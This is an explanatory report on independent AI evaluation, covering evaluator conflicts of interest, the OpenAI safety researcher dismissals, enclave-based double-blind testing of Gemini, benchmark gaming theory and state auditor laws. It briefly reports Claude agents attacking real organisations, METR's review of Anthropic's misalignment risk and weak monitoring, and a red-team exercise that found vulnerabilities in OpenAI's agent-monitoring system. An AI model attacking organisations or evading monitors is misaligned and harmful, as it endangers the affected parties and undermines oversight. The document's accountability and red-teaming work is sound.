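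Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Public announcements confirm the investment and the assessment agreement but don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that it does, and he leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

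Such a stake could bias Goodfire either way. Anthropic might benefit as a competitor if Goodfire found OpenAI careless, but as an investor it would benefit if Goodfire kept OpenAI as a satisfied client. A simpler worry is that an embedded assessor may see OpenAI's unreleased work and leak it to Anthropic. Scale's customers had a similar worry after Meta invested in Scale. OpenAI has the most to lose from a leak and chose Goodfire nineteen months after the investment, so it presumably thought the risk acceptable. Goodfire could reassure everyone else by publishing the size of any remaining stake and whether it brings a board seat or rights to information.

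The relatives whose shares AEF-1 considers are spouses, partners and dependants. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, then evaluates it with money from their father's charity. No specific question on the checklist would catch this. Transluce's recusal rule has the same limit. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a recusal rule that extends to immediate family, which would ordinarily include a sister.

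Friendships and past working relationships are harder to write rules for. AI evaluation is a small field, and the same people are often involved in several organisations. One METR board member, for instance, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Banning friendships with people at AI companies would disqualify a large part of the field, and requiring disclosure would produce long lists that few people would read. It makes more sense to ask about a few close ties, such as sharing a home, owning a business together or having recently reported to the person whose work is under review.

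### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The best-known accusation of this kind concerns METR. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. He linked this to safety reviews he considered favourable. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it.

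Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Forbes has estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

There is little evidence for the link to METR. METR names many of its donors, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. But the list is openly incomplete, and it includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, that pass on other people's money. The list alone therefore can't rule out a connection.

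Moskovitz's reply answers the charge that he profits personally, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about dependence, because a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares has less to give away if they fall. Such a foundation may also aim to reduce the dangers of AI and be willing to fund work that reflects badly on Anthropic. Its shareholdings don't show which motive is stronger. Bak-Coleman expected the reply that investors had moved their stakes into charities, and answered that his concern was the structure and whether the public would trust it.

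AEF-1 could require evaluators to ask any donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of their revenue about stakes in AI companies, and to publish the answers. Small donors could stay private.

### Who pays for the work

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It took no payment for its report on an incident at OpenAI. Its funding comes from gifts from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, roughly six times the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

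AI companies give METR free use of their models, which METR calls "significant" without giving a value. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy much of this use at the public price, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or an interview with the people who trained it. Refusing payment therefore removes METR's dependence on developers for money but not for access.

Few evaluators can raise that much. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. Embedding evaluators at every large developer all year round would require funding for many more staff.

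Anthropic has a paid arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company that is also its commercial partner. Payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. A large firm also has the advantages of available staff and not depending on philanthropists. The partnership is the bigger problem, because a firm in Accenture's position could lose other business as well as its fee if it displeased Anthropic.

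Suppose a firm earns $5 million for evaluating Anthropic, and a harsh report would add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing Anthropic's business. If the evaluation is its only work for Anthropic, the harsh report has an expected cost of $0.5 million. If it also earns $100 million from a partnership with Anthropic, the expected cost is $10.5 million, more than twice the fee. In the second case, a cautious manager has good reason to ask for softer wording, even if the evaluators are scrupulous. A limit on the firm's other business with Anthropic, like the limit on what else auditors can sell their clients, would help. Without one, the two companies could disclose how much that business is worth.

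This calculation does not show that Accenture has softened anything. METR's record is some evidence of how a developer reacts to criticism from an evaluator it does not pay.

### Critical reviews and the next invitation

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. An evaluator that wants to see the next model may cut a harsh sentence from its report even if the developer makes no threat, and AEF-1 can't guarantee further access because it covers one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure on researchers who depend on industry for the means to do their work.

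METR has nevertheless published serious criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026, it used non-public material shared by Anthropic to review the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026).

In August, Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data for the study of research speed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic later signed an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations.

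On 20 October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

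The public version left out some examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was able to warn readers about this, but could not give them the evidence they would need to check it.

A developer can also use a review like this one for publicity. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, titles its section on the review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", and a company's press office could cite the finding of low risk without mentioning the questions about methodology.

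These reviews are good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and be invited back, but weaker evidence that evaluators in general can. METR is well known, and journalists would notice if Anthropic dropped it after a bad review, whereas a small evaluator could be dropped unnoticed. Outsiders also can't tell how many criticisms evaluators toned down before publication. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period, perhaps two years or the next four models, would ease the pressure to soften criticism, provided the developer couldn't end it because of a finding.

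### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator gets much of its information from the company's employees, who depend on the company even more than the evaluator does. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", and the company spoke of a breach of trust.

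Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

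OpenAI disputes this account. It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still break a rule about which information to share or how to send it. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Neither the dispute nor OpenAI's denial establishes whether the company retaliated. To judge that, an outsider would need the messages, the policy and a record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

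OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to keep METR out or suppress bad news in general. But an approved exercise covers what both sides agreed to examine, and employees may know of a problem that no evaluator has thought to ask about. If they are unsure what they can safely mention, the evaluator may never hear of it.

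A contract for embedded evaluation could reduce that uncertainty by listing the subjects staff may discuss freely, providing a channel for questions about anything else, and barring the company from punishing an employee for answering an evaluator honestly. It would also have to protect legitimate secrets, or an employee could excuse any leak as a conversation about safety. In the meantime, OpenAI could publish the rule it believes the three researchers broke without revealing the information they handled.

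## Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

An evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the evaluator can rarely check whether the developer complied. Epoch AI once had to use OpenAI's website to test a model on FrontierMath questions that it had withheld entirely from OpenAI.

The alternative is to send the model to the evaluator. Companies that sell face recognition submit their programs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs them on data it keeps secret, according to *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues. AI developers are much less willing to hand over a leading model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model. In *Double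 Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received such weights to keep a test secret.

Evaluators have usually been the side that reveals its secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Trask and colleagues propose that both sides encrypt their secrets and send them to a computer that neither can look inside.

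### The test of Google's Gemini

On 27 August 2026, five organisations announced that they had done this with a commercial model.

- Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the computer, which was in its own cloud.
- MLCommons supplied questions from AILuminate, its safety test.
- AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, ran the test and graded the answers.
- OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that manages the exchange.
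- Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

The AILuminate questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The term "frontier-class" overstates the model's standing, since Google had released it a year earlier as the cheapest in its family.

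Nobody published a score from the pilot. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence, as a descriptive assessment with some small-scale figures. The pilot showed that the method can work with a real company's model and a real secret test, but the public learned nothing from it about Gemini's safety.

The pilot's participants also wrote the technical paper about it. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and Trask lists both Google and OpenMined. Google also funded PySyft early on. AVERI took no payment for the work. The paper describes the pilot's weaknesses openly, which is the best reason to take it seriously despite these ties.

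### How the computer keeps both secrets

The method depends on an enclave, a protected area of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't read its contents. A test has six steps.

1. One party rents the computer and starts the enclave. This party can switch it off, but has no other special power over it. The processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
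2. The chip proves what software it is running. Its manufacturer has burned secret numbers into it, from which it derives a key for signing messages. The chip takes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list.
3. Each party checks the proof. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. A random number supplied by the party confirms that the proof is new. The hashes have to match those of the software both parties agreed to use.
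4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the code that asks them. Both uploads travel encrypted.
5. Each party reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

A hash shows that software has not changed, but it doesn't show what the software does. The design therefore requires public source code that produces the same program every time anyone builds it. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare hashes. If the operator has substituted different software, one honest person can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

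The code for running a model can itself contain trade secrets. PySyft lets a party black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do things like adding two tables of numbers, and none can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve the code without reading all of it.

An enclave keeps the developer from ever having the test questions in readable form, so they can't end up in the next model's training data through a forgotten log file. That could happen under an ordinary promise of secrecy, where the developer has the questions and agrees not to use them.

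### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

Enclaves are meant to protect customers who don't trust the company that rents them computers, unless that company colludes with the chip maker. In this pilot, AVERI was testing a model from the same company that rented out the computer.

The pilot also fell short of the design in three ways. First, Gemini relied on some of Google's private code, which the engineers could not replace in the time they had, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knew and accepted this. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. Third, Google's own service signed and verified the proof of what was running.

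Enclaves also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several known kinds of attack, including side channels, in which an attacker works out a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Whoever houses the computer has the best opportunity to try these attacks, and here that was Google.

There is no evidence that Google tried to read the questions. The arrangement protected AVERI well against carelessness but less well against deliberate cheating by Google, although that would have required deception that several of Google's own engineers might have noticed. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would have removed much of the remaining doubt. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial that came closer to this. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran the trial on a Microsoft computer,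 and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the proof. But the trial had no real secrets to protect, since it used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

### What "double-blind" means here

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" to mean that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the questions. The term has a different meaning in medical trials, where neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug, so their hopes can't affect the results.

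AVERI's graders knew that the answers came from Google's model, so encryption would not have stopped any bias for or against Google from affecting their grades. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are closer to being blind in the medical sense, because they vote before they learn the models' names. The 2025 paper's term, "mutual privacy", describes the Google pilot more accurately than "blind" does.

AVERI could get both kinds of blindness by mixing Gemini's answers with answers from other models and removing the names before grading. This would cost little, though a model's style might be hard to disguise completely.

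### One question from its author to a score

The enclave protects only the middle of a question's journey.

| Stage | What happened in the pilot | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A supplier wrote the question under a secrecy agreement | That the supplier and MLCommons kept it secret |
| Encrypting | AVERI encrypted the question | AVERI's staff |
| Checking the computer | The chip signed a list of its software, and Google's service verified it | Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips, and Google |
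| Approving the code | AVERI accepted code that it could not fully inspect | That Google's code did not copy the question |
| Answering | The model that Google uploaded wrote an answer | That the public uses the same model |
| Grading | AVERI's staff decrypted the answer and graded it | The scoring rule and the graders |
| Publishing | AVERI reported privately to Google | Whoever decided to withhold the score |

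Trask and colleagues describe no check that Google uploaded the same model it sells. The signed proof covers the software in the enclave, and an altered model could run on the same software. This is a practical concern, because Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. To check this, an evaluator could put the same 500 practice questions, which are no longer secret, to the model in the enclave and to the public one. If one refused 95% of dangerous requests and the other 90%, the gap would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The public product may also have filters that run outside the model, which a test of the model alone would miss.

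The grading is just as hard for an outsider to check, because only AVERI saw the answers. A second organisation could grade a sample of them. If a program can do the grading, it could run inside the enclave. *Attestable Audits* proposes using protected hardware both to keep a computation secret and to prove that it ran correctly. The chip could then sign the score together with the hash of the program that produced it.

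None of this helps if the parties keep the score private. It isn't publicly known whether Google could have vetoed publication or AVERI never intended to publish. A private report is reasonable for the first trial of a new testing setup. But if buyers or regulators will rely on a test, the parties should agree before it starts that the evaluator will publish the score, whatever it is.

### Time, cost and the size of the model

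Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, according to NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of its H100 processor, not data from the pilot. Trask and colleagues give no cost in money, but they say the main burden is now legal agreements and code review.

In the 2024 trial, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The computer took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest of the time proposing, reading and approving. Their share would presumably be larger with a real model and a company's lawyers involved.

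Participants in that trial asked for something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows beside a secure address, and Trask and colleagues have made this a long-term goal. A padlock would save a lot of time, but it wouldn't show who had verified the proof, which was what an outsider most needed to know in the Google pilot.

The pilot ran on a single H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, a common format. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such processors for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to link many protected processors, but the timing of messages between them could then reveal how the model works. Until they solve this, the method will suit small models better than the large ones that evaluators worry about most.

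### Searching private training data

Evaluators may also want to know what a model learned from. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes an earlier project with EleutherAI, a group that researches language models. EleutherAI held a private collection of more than 200,000 documents, and the evaluator wanted to know whether the documents contained information on certain biological agents. For safety, the project used three fairly harmless agents.

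The evaluator first received invented documents in the same format as the real ones, and used them to write and test a search program. EleutherAI read and approved the program, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released only a summary.

| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant (precision) | Relevant documents that the search found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
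| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

OpenMined wanted only a yes or no for each agent, and for that purpose missing some documents matters little. If a collection held ten documents on influenza and the search had a separate 57% chance of finding each, it would miss all ten less than once in a thousand times. (The real risk is higher, because similar documents tend to escape together. Many of the missed ones were about commercial products and reagents.)

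The false alarms are a bigger problem. Only 11% of the documents flagged for RSV were relevant, so the search might well flag something in a collection with no relevant documents. Somebody has to read the flagged documents to tell whether they are relevant, and only EleutherAI could. A company with something to hide could falsely report that they were all harmless.

This arrangement also protected the evaluator less than an enclave would, since EleutherAI saw exactly what the evaluator was looking for. OpenMined acknowledges that evaluators need better proof that the search ran as agreed and on the promised data. An enclave could prove that an agreed program had searched a particular file, but not that the file contained all of the model's training data. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

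### Why hiding the questions is not enough

A developer that has never seen a test's questions may still know which subjects they cover, and can then train hard on those subjects and neglect the rest. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game between one evaluator and one developer.

Let f(θ) be how well a model θ performs on a task f, and let μ(f) be that task's share of importance to society. The evaluator wants the model with the highest value of

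U(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

added up over every task that matters, but it has tests for only some of them. It announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then tests it. The developer cares only about its expected score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Suppose instead that the evaluator secretly draws one of its tasks at random, and the developer doesn't know which tasks it has. The developer then prepares for whatever it thinks might come up. If b(f) is the probability it gives to task f, Truong and colleagues prove that

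best possible U − actual U ≤ 4B × TV(μ, b)

Here B is the largest gap between the best and worst possible performance on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and b.

Suppose three hazards have importance 40%, 30% and 30%, and the evaluator has no test for the third. If the evaluator publishes its list, the developer ignores that hazard. If it hides the list, the developer might expect to be tested on the three with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. The distance is 5%, and the loss is at most 20% of B. In that case the developer works on the third hazard because it doesn't know that the evaluator can't test it.

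This works only if the developer's beliefs are nearly right. Once the distance reaches 25%, the formula gives no useful guarantee, because the loss can never exceed B anyway. The developer also has to believe that the evaluator may test for more than it does. AILuminate publishes its twelve hazard categories, so in this model a developer has no reason to prepare for a thirteenth.

### Why a hidden test wears out

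One random task gives a very noisy score. Using more tasks reduces the noise, but each round then tells the developer more about what the evaluator tends to ask. With k tasks in each round, the standard error of the score is roughly σ/√k, where σ is the spread of a model's scores across tasks. After t rounds, the upper limit on the loss is

4B × kt/(kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter. The table takes N as 400 and σ as 20 points.

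| Tasks per round | Standard error of each score | kt/(kt + N) after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 6% |
| 4 | 10 points | 20% |
| 16 | 5 points | 50% |

The evaluator can escape this trade-off by adding new tasks as it finds out what its test misses, for example from users' reports of failures, so that the developer is always learning about a changing test. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, giving the evaluator tests for only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing unless the evaluator made corrections, in which case it rose and then fell. Faster corrections kept it lower. The worst results came from publishing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

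Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. With the table's figures and a correction rate of 10% per round, the formula gives about one task, which would leave a standard error of nearly 20 points, too imprecise for most buyers. The number is so low because the formula adds the score's variance to the developer's advantage as if the two mattered equally. They call the formula a heuristic, and its numbers are less useful than its general implication that an evaluator can reveal more if it corrects its test quickly.

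The model assumes that developers only want to maximise their scores and do so without error, whereas real developers have other goals and make mistakes. A more serious limit, where conflicts of interest are concerned, is that it also assumes a benevolent evaluator. An evaluator could give a favoured developer a large advantage by secretly telling it which tasks were coming, and the secrecy that stops other developers from gaming the test would also hide the leak.

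### What a custodian should publish

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken*, Truong and colleagues recommend, much as Esposito and Zhang do, keeping the questions secret and publishing the test's design, including evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to. Their example is the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT because a server can record every question, while a student forgets most of them.

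This advice is hard to reconcile with the game, because developers can learn from a published design which subjects to train for, and that is all they need to specialise. The paper is also inconsistent about scoring. It treats the rule that combines individual marks into a total as content to hide, but also calls for public scoring criteria. When some developers are the custodian's customers, the rule should be public so that outsiders can check whether it favours those developers.

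A custodian could satisfy most of what both papers call for by publishing its scoring rule and a list of more hazards than it can test in one round, while keeping secret which ones it will test. Developers would know what society expects of their models without knowing which hazards they could skip.

Publishing the questions as well would let outsiders find mistakes in them. HELM, a Stanford test, publishes nearly everything for this reason, despite the risk that developers will train on it. Hiding the questions can let errors go uncorrected for a long time, as happened with FrontierMath. Enclaves might let outsiders find errors without seeing the questions. An outside mathematician could submit a program that runs several companies' models on the hidden problems and lists the problems on which the models agree with each other but not with the stored answer. The custodian would approve the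 program, and the mathematician would receive only the problem numbers. The mathematician could then report these to the custodian, which would still have to correct any errors but could not claim to be unaware of them.

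## Laws that license or require independent AI verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Evaluators such as METR and Transluce have so far worked under rules that evaluators wrote themselves, including AEF-1, and no public authority can punish them for breaking those rules. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws that give the state some say in who checks AI systems and on what terms.

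A legislature can create a designation that evaluators may apply for, without requiring developers to use designated evaluators. It can bar anyone from selling AI audits without registering. It can also require developers to hire an outside auditor. A legislature can adopt any of these measures without the others, and no state has yet adopted all three.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut HB 5222 |
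|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2026 | 9 September | 9 September | 6 July | 2 June |
| What it does | Offers a designation | Makes auditors register | Makes large developers hire an auditor | Offers a designation, as a pilot |
| Main date | State writes the criteria by January 2028 | No unregistered audits from January 2029 | Yearly audits from January 2028 | October 2027 to March 2031 |
| Who supervises verifiers | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants | Nobody | Department of Consumer Protection |
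| How a verifier loses its status | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to come | Removal from the register | It has no status to lose | The commissioner revokes its approval |

None of these dates has arrived, so there is no record yet of how any of the laws works in practice.

### California's voluntary designation

SB 813 was bolder in its 2025 version. Private bodies would have certified that developers took heightened care, and withdrawn the certificate from a model that fell short, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a later draft with a new state commission for AI safety, and lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source.

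The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), dropped both ideas. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation and the procedures for ending a designation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats 2028 as the date by which would-be verifiers must be designated, but the deadline applies only to the agency.

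Developers do not have to hire a designated verifier, but those that do may gain some credibility with customers and a little help in court, where an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

The agency must at least consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest, and whether the company it assesses controls it or is necessary to its operation. A verifier may charge the company a market rate, but its pay must not depend on the result. The law has no specific rule on who may own a verifier or on staff who used to work for the company, so the agency will have to decide whether to add one. Each designated verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in funding or governance that is relevant to its independence.

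### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 is stricter and mandatory. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Much of what evaluators do now probably falls outside that definition. For example, METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating was not about compliance.

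The law sets four main limits on a registered auditor and its staff.

- The auditor may not audit a company if it has any financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not review its own work, such as a control that it designed or ran for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
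- Nobody working on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while the audit lasts.

The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic disclosed the talks. In an audit covered by the law, such talks would have been banned even if disclosed, but only until the audit ended. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining the company for twelve months afterwards, but the legislature removed that rule. An auditor can therefore start negotiating as soon as the audit ends, and one who plans to do so has a reason to be lenient throughout it.

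The auditor must give the company a report that lists any gaps in the evidence, but neither has to publish it. The public register will show each auditor's name, services, certifications and standard procedures, but it is not required to show the auditor's owners or clients. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the four limits above, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

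The agency can investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint. It can also remove an auditor that has broken the law, after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. But few people seem likely to complain that an auditor was too lenient. The audited company has no reason to complain about a lenient report, and its competitors and customers may never see it. That mostly leaves the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

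### Illinois's compulsory audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this the only American AI law that requires such audits.

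The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, which mainly requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes the framework, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the framework requires little, and a careless reader could take that as a finding that the developer's models are safe.

The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the Act sets no minimum size for such an interest. Payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. The Act has no rule on past or future jobs, but the audit report must name everyone who worked on it, list their conflicts of interest and describe how the auditor handles conflicts.

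Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions and describes its reasons. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. METR had obtained the right to tell readers whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings, but the Act does not guarantee auditors that right.

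The Act also does not protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the outside auditor. It covers only reports to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some employees would probably want protection before speaking frankly to an auditor.

Under the Act, a developer that fails to obtain an independent audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor, and nobody in Illinois has the power to license or remove auditors.

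### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222, a broad consumer protection law, on 2 June 2026 (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026). One section of the law lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five AI verifiers, which developers can choose whether to use (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-100*, 2026).

Under the statute, each applicant proposes which harms it will look for, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. An announcement by Fathom instead describes these verifiers as checking products against safety standards set by the state. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verifiers should not decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation. Commercial incentives are one reason to agree, since a verifier that sets the standard and also earns fees from companies that meet it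 will be tempted to set it low.

The section contains no specific rules on payment, ownership or former employment, but applicants must describe their own policies for staying independent. The commissioner has broad power to revoke an approval, including when a verifier turns out not to be independent, its process is misleading, or its continued participation would be against the public interest. The commissioner can also revoke approval if a serious flaw in the verifier's methods leads to a verified model causing the kind of harm the verifier was meant to prevent. This gives verifiers a good reason to be careful, but it applies only after the harm has occurred.

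Developers have a reason to volunteer because they can present their verification as evidence if someone sues over an injury or damaged property, unless they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. They cannot use the verification against the state. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts, which is a short time to learn whether the verifiers prevent rare harms.

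### A verifier with two conflicts

Suppose a firm called Marlow earns $4 million a year advising a large AI developer, partly on how to write its safety framework. A rival developer owns 15% of Marlow. The first developer now wants Marlow to audit it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow helped write the framework | No explicit ban | Forbidden | Open until the agency writes its criteria |
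| Marlow also gives unrelated advice | Depends on what "financial interest" means | Forbidden if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence | The agency must consider whether it affects Marlow's judgement |
| A rival owns 15% of Marlow | Not forbidden | Forbidden on the same test | No specific rule, but a possible ground for suspension |
| Required disclosure | Conflicts of the staff on the audit, in the published report | None about Marlow's owners or clients | Relevant changes in funding, to the agency and legislature |

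The outcome in Illinois is the hardest to predict, because the Act does not define a financial interest. The term most naturally means shares or a loan. A consulting contract gives Marlow a strong reason to keep the developer happy, but a court could treat it as payment for services, which the Act allows. The Act also requires an "independent" audit under generally accepted auditing standards, and a judge might well decide that auditors who check their own work meet neither condition. Given this uncertainty, and because the developer would pay any fine, its lawyers would probably advise it to hire another auditor. Accenture, which is both Anthropic's paid evaluator and its commercial partner, would raise the same question if it became Anthropic's auditor in Illinois.

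The Illinois ban doesn't cover the rival's stake, because it applies only to interests between the auditor and the company it audits. The published report could also omit the stake, because the Act requires the auditor to list the conflicts of its personnel, not its shareholders. Illinois requires privately held developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, and it could easily require the same of auditors. The example is plausible, since Goodfire has taken investment from Anthropic and agreed to assess OpenAI.

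California's test is broad enough to cover the 15% stake, but its breadth leaves Marlow to judge itself first. Marlow could decide in good faith that the stake is harmless, and the agency might never learn of the decision. If Marlow were a licensed accountancy firm, it would apply its profession's code instead.

Neither state's law clearly addresses donations, such as those Transluce receives from Anthropic employees. The Illinois ban would probably not apply, because employees are not the developer. In California, the answer would again depend on what is reasonable.

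### Federal proposals and the European code

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a verifier licensed through the Department of Commerce, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposes assessments twice a year. It would override some state AI laws. It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, so they would face less financial risk from careless work. Both were still proposals in October 2026. If Congress passes an equivalent audit requirement, Illinois can let developers comply with the federal rules instead of its own.

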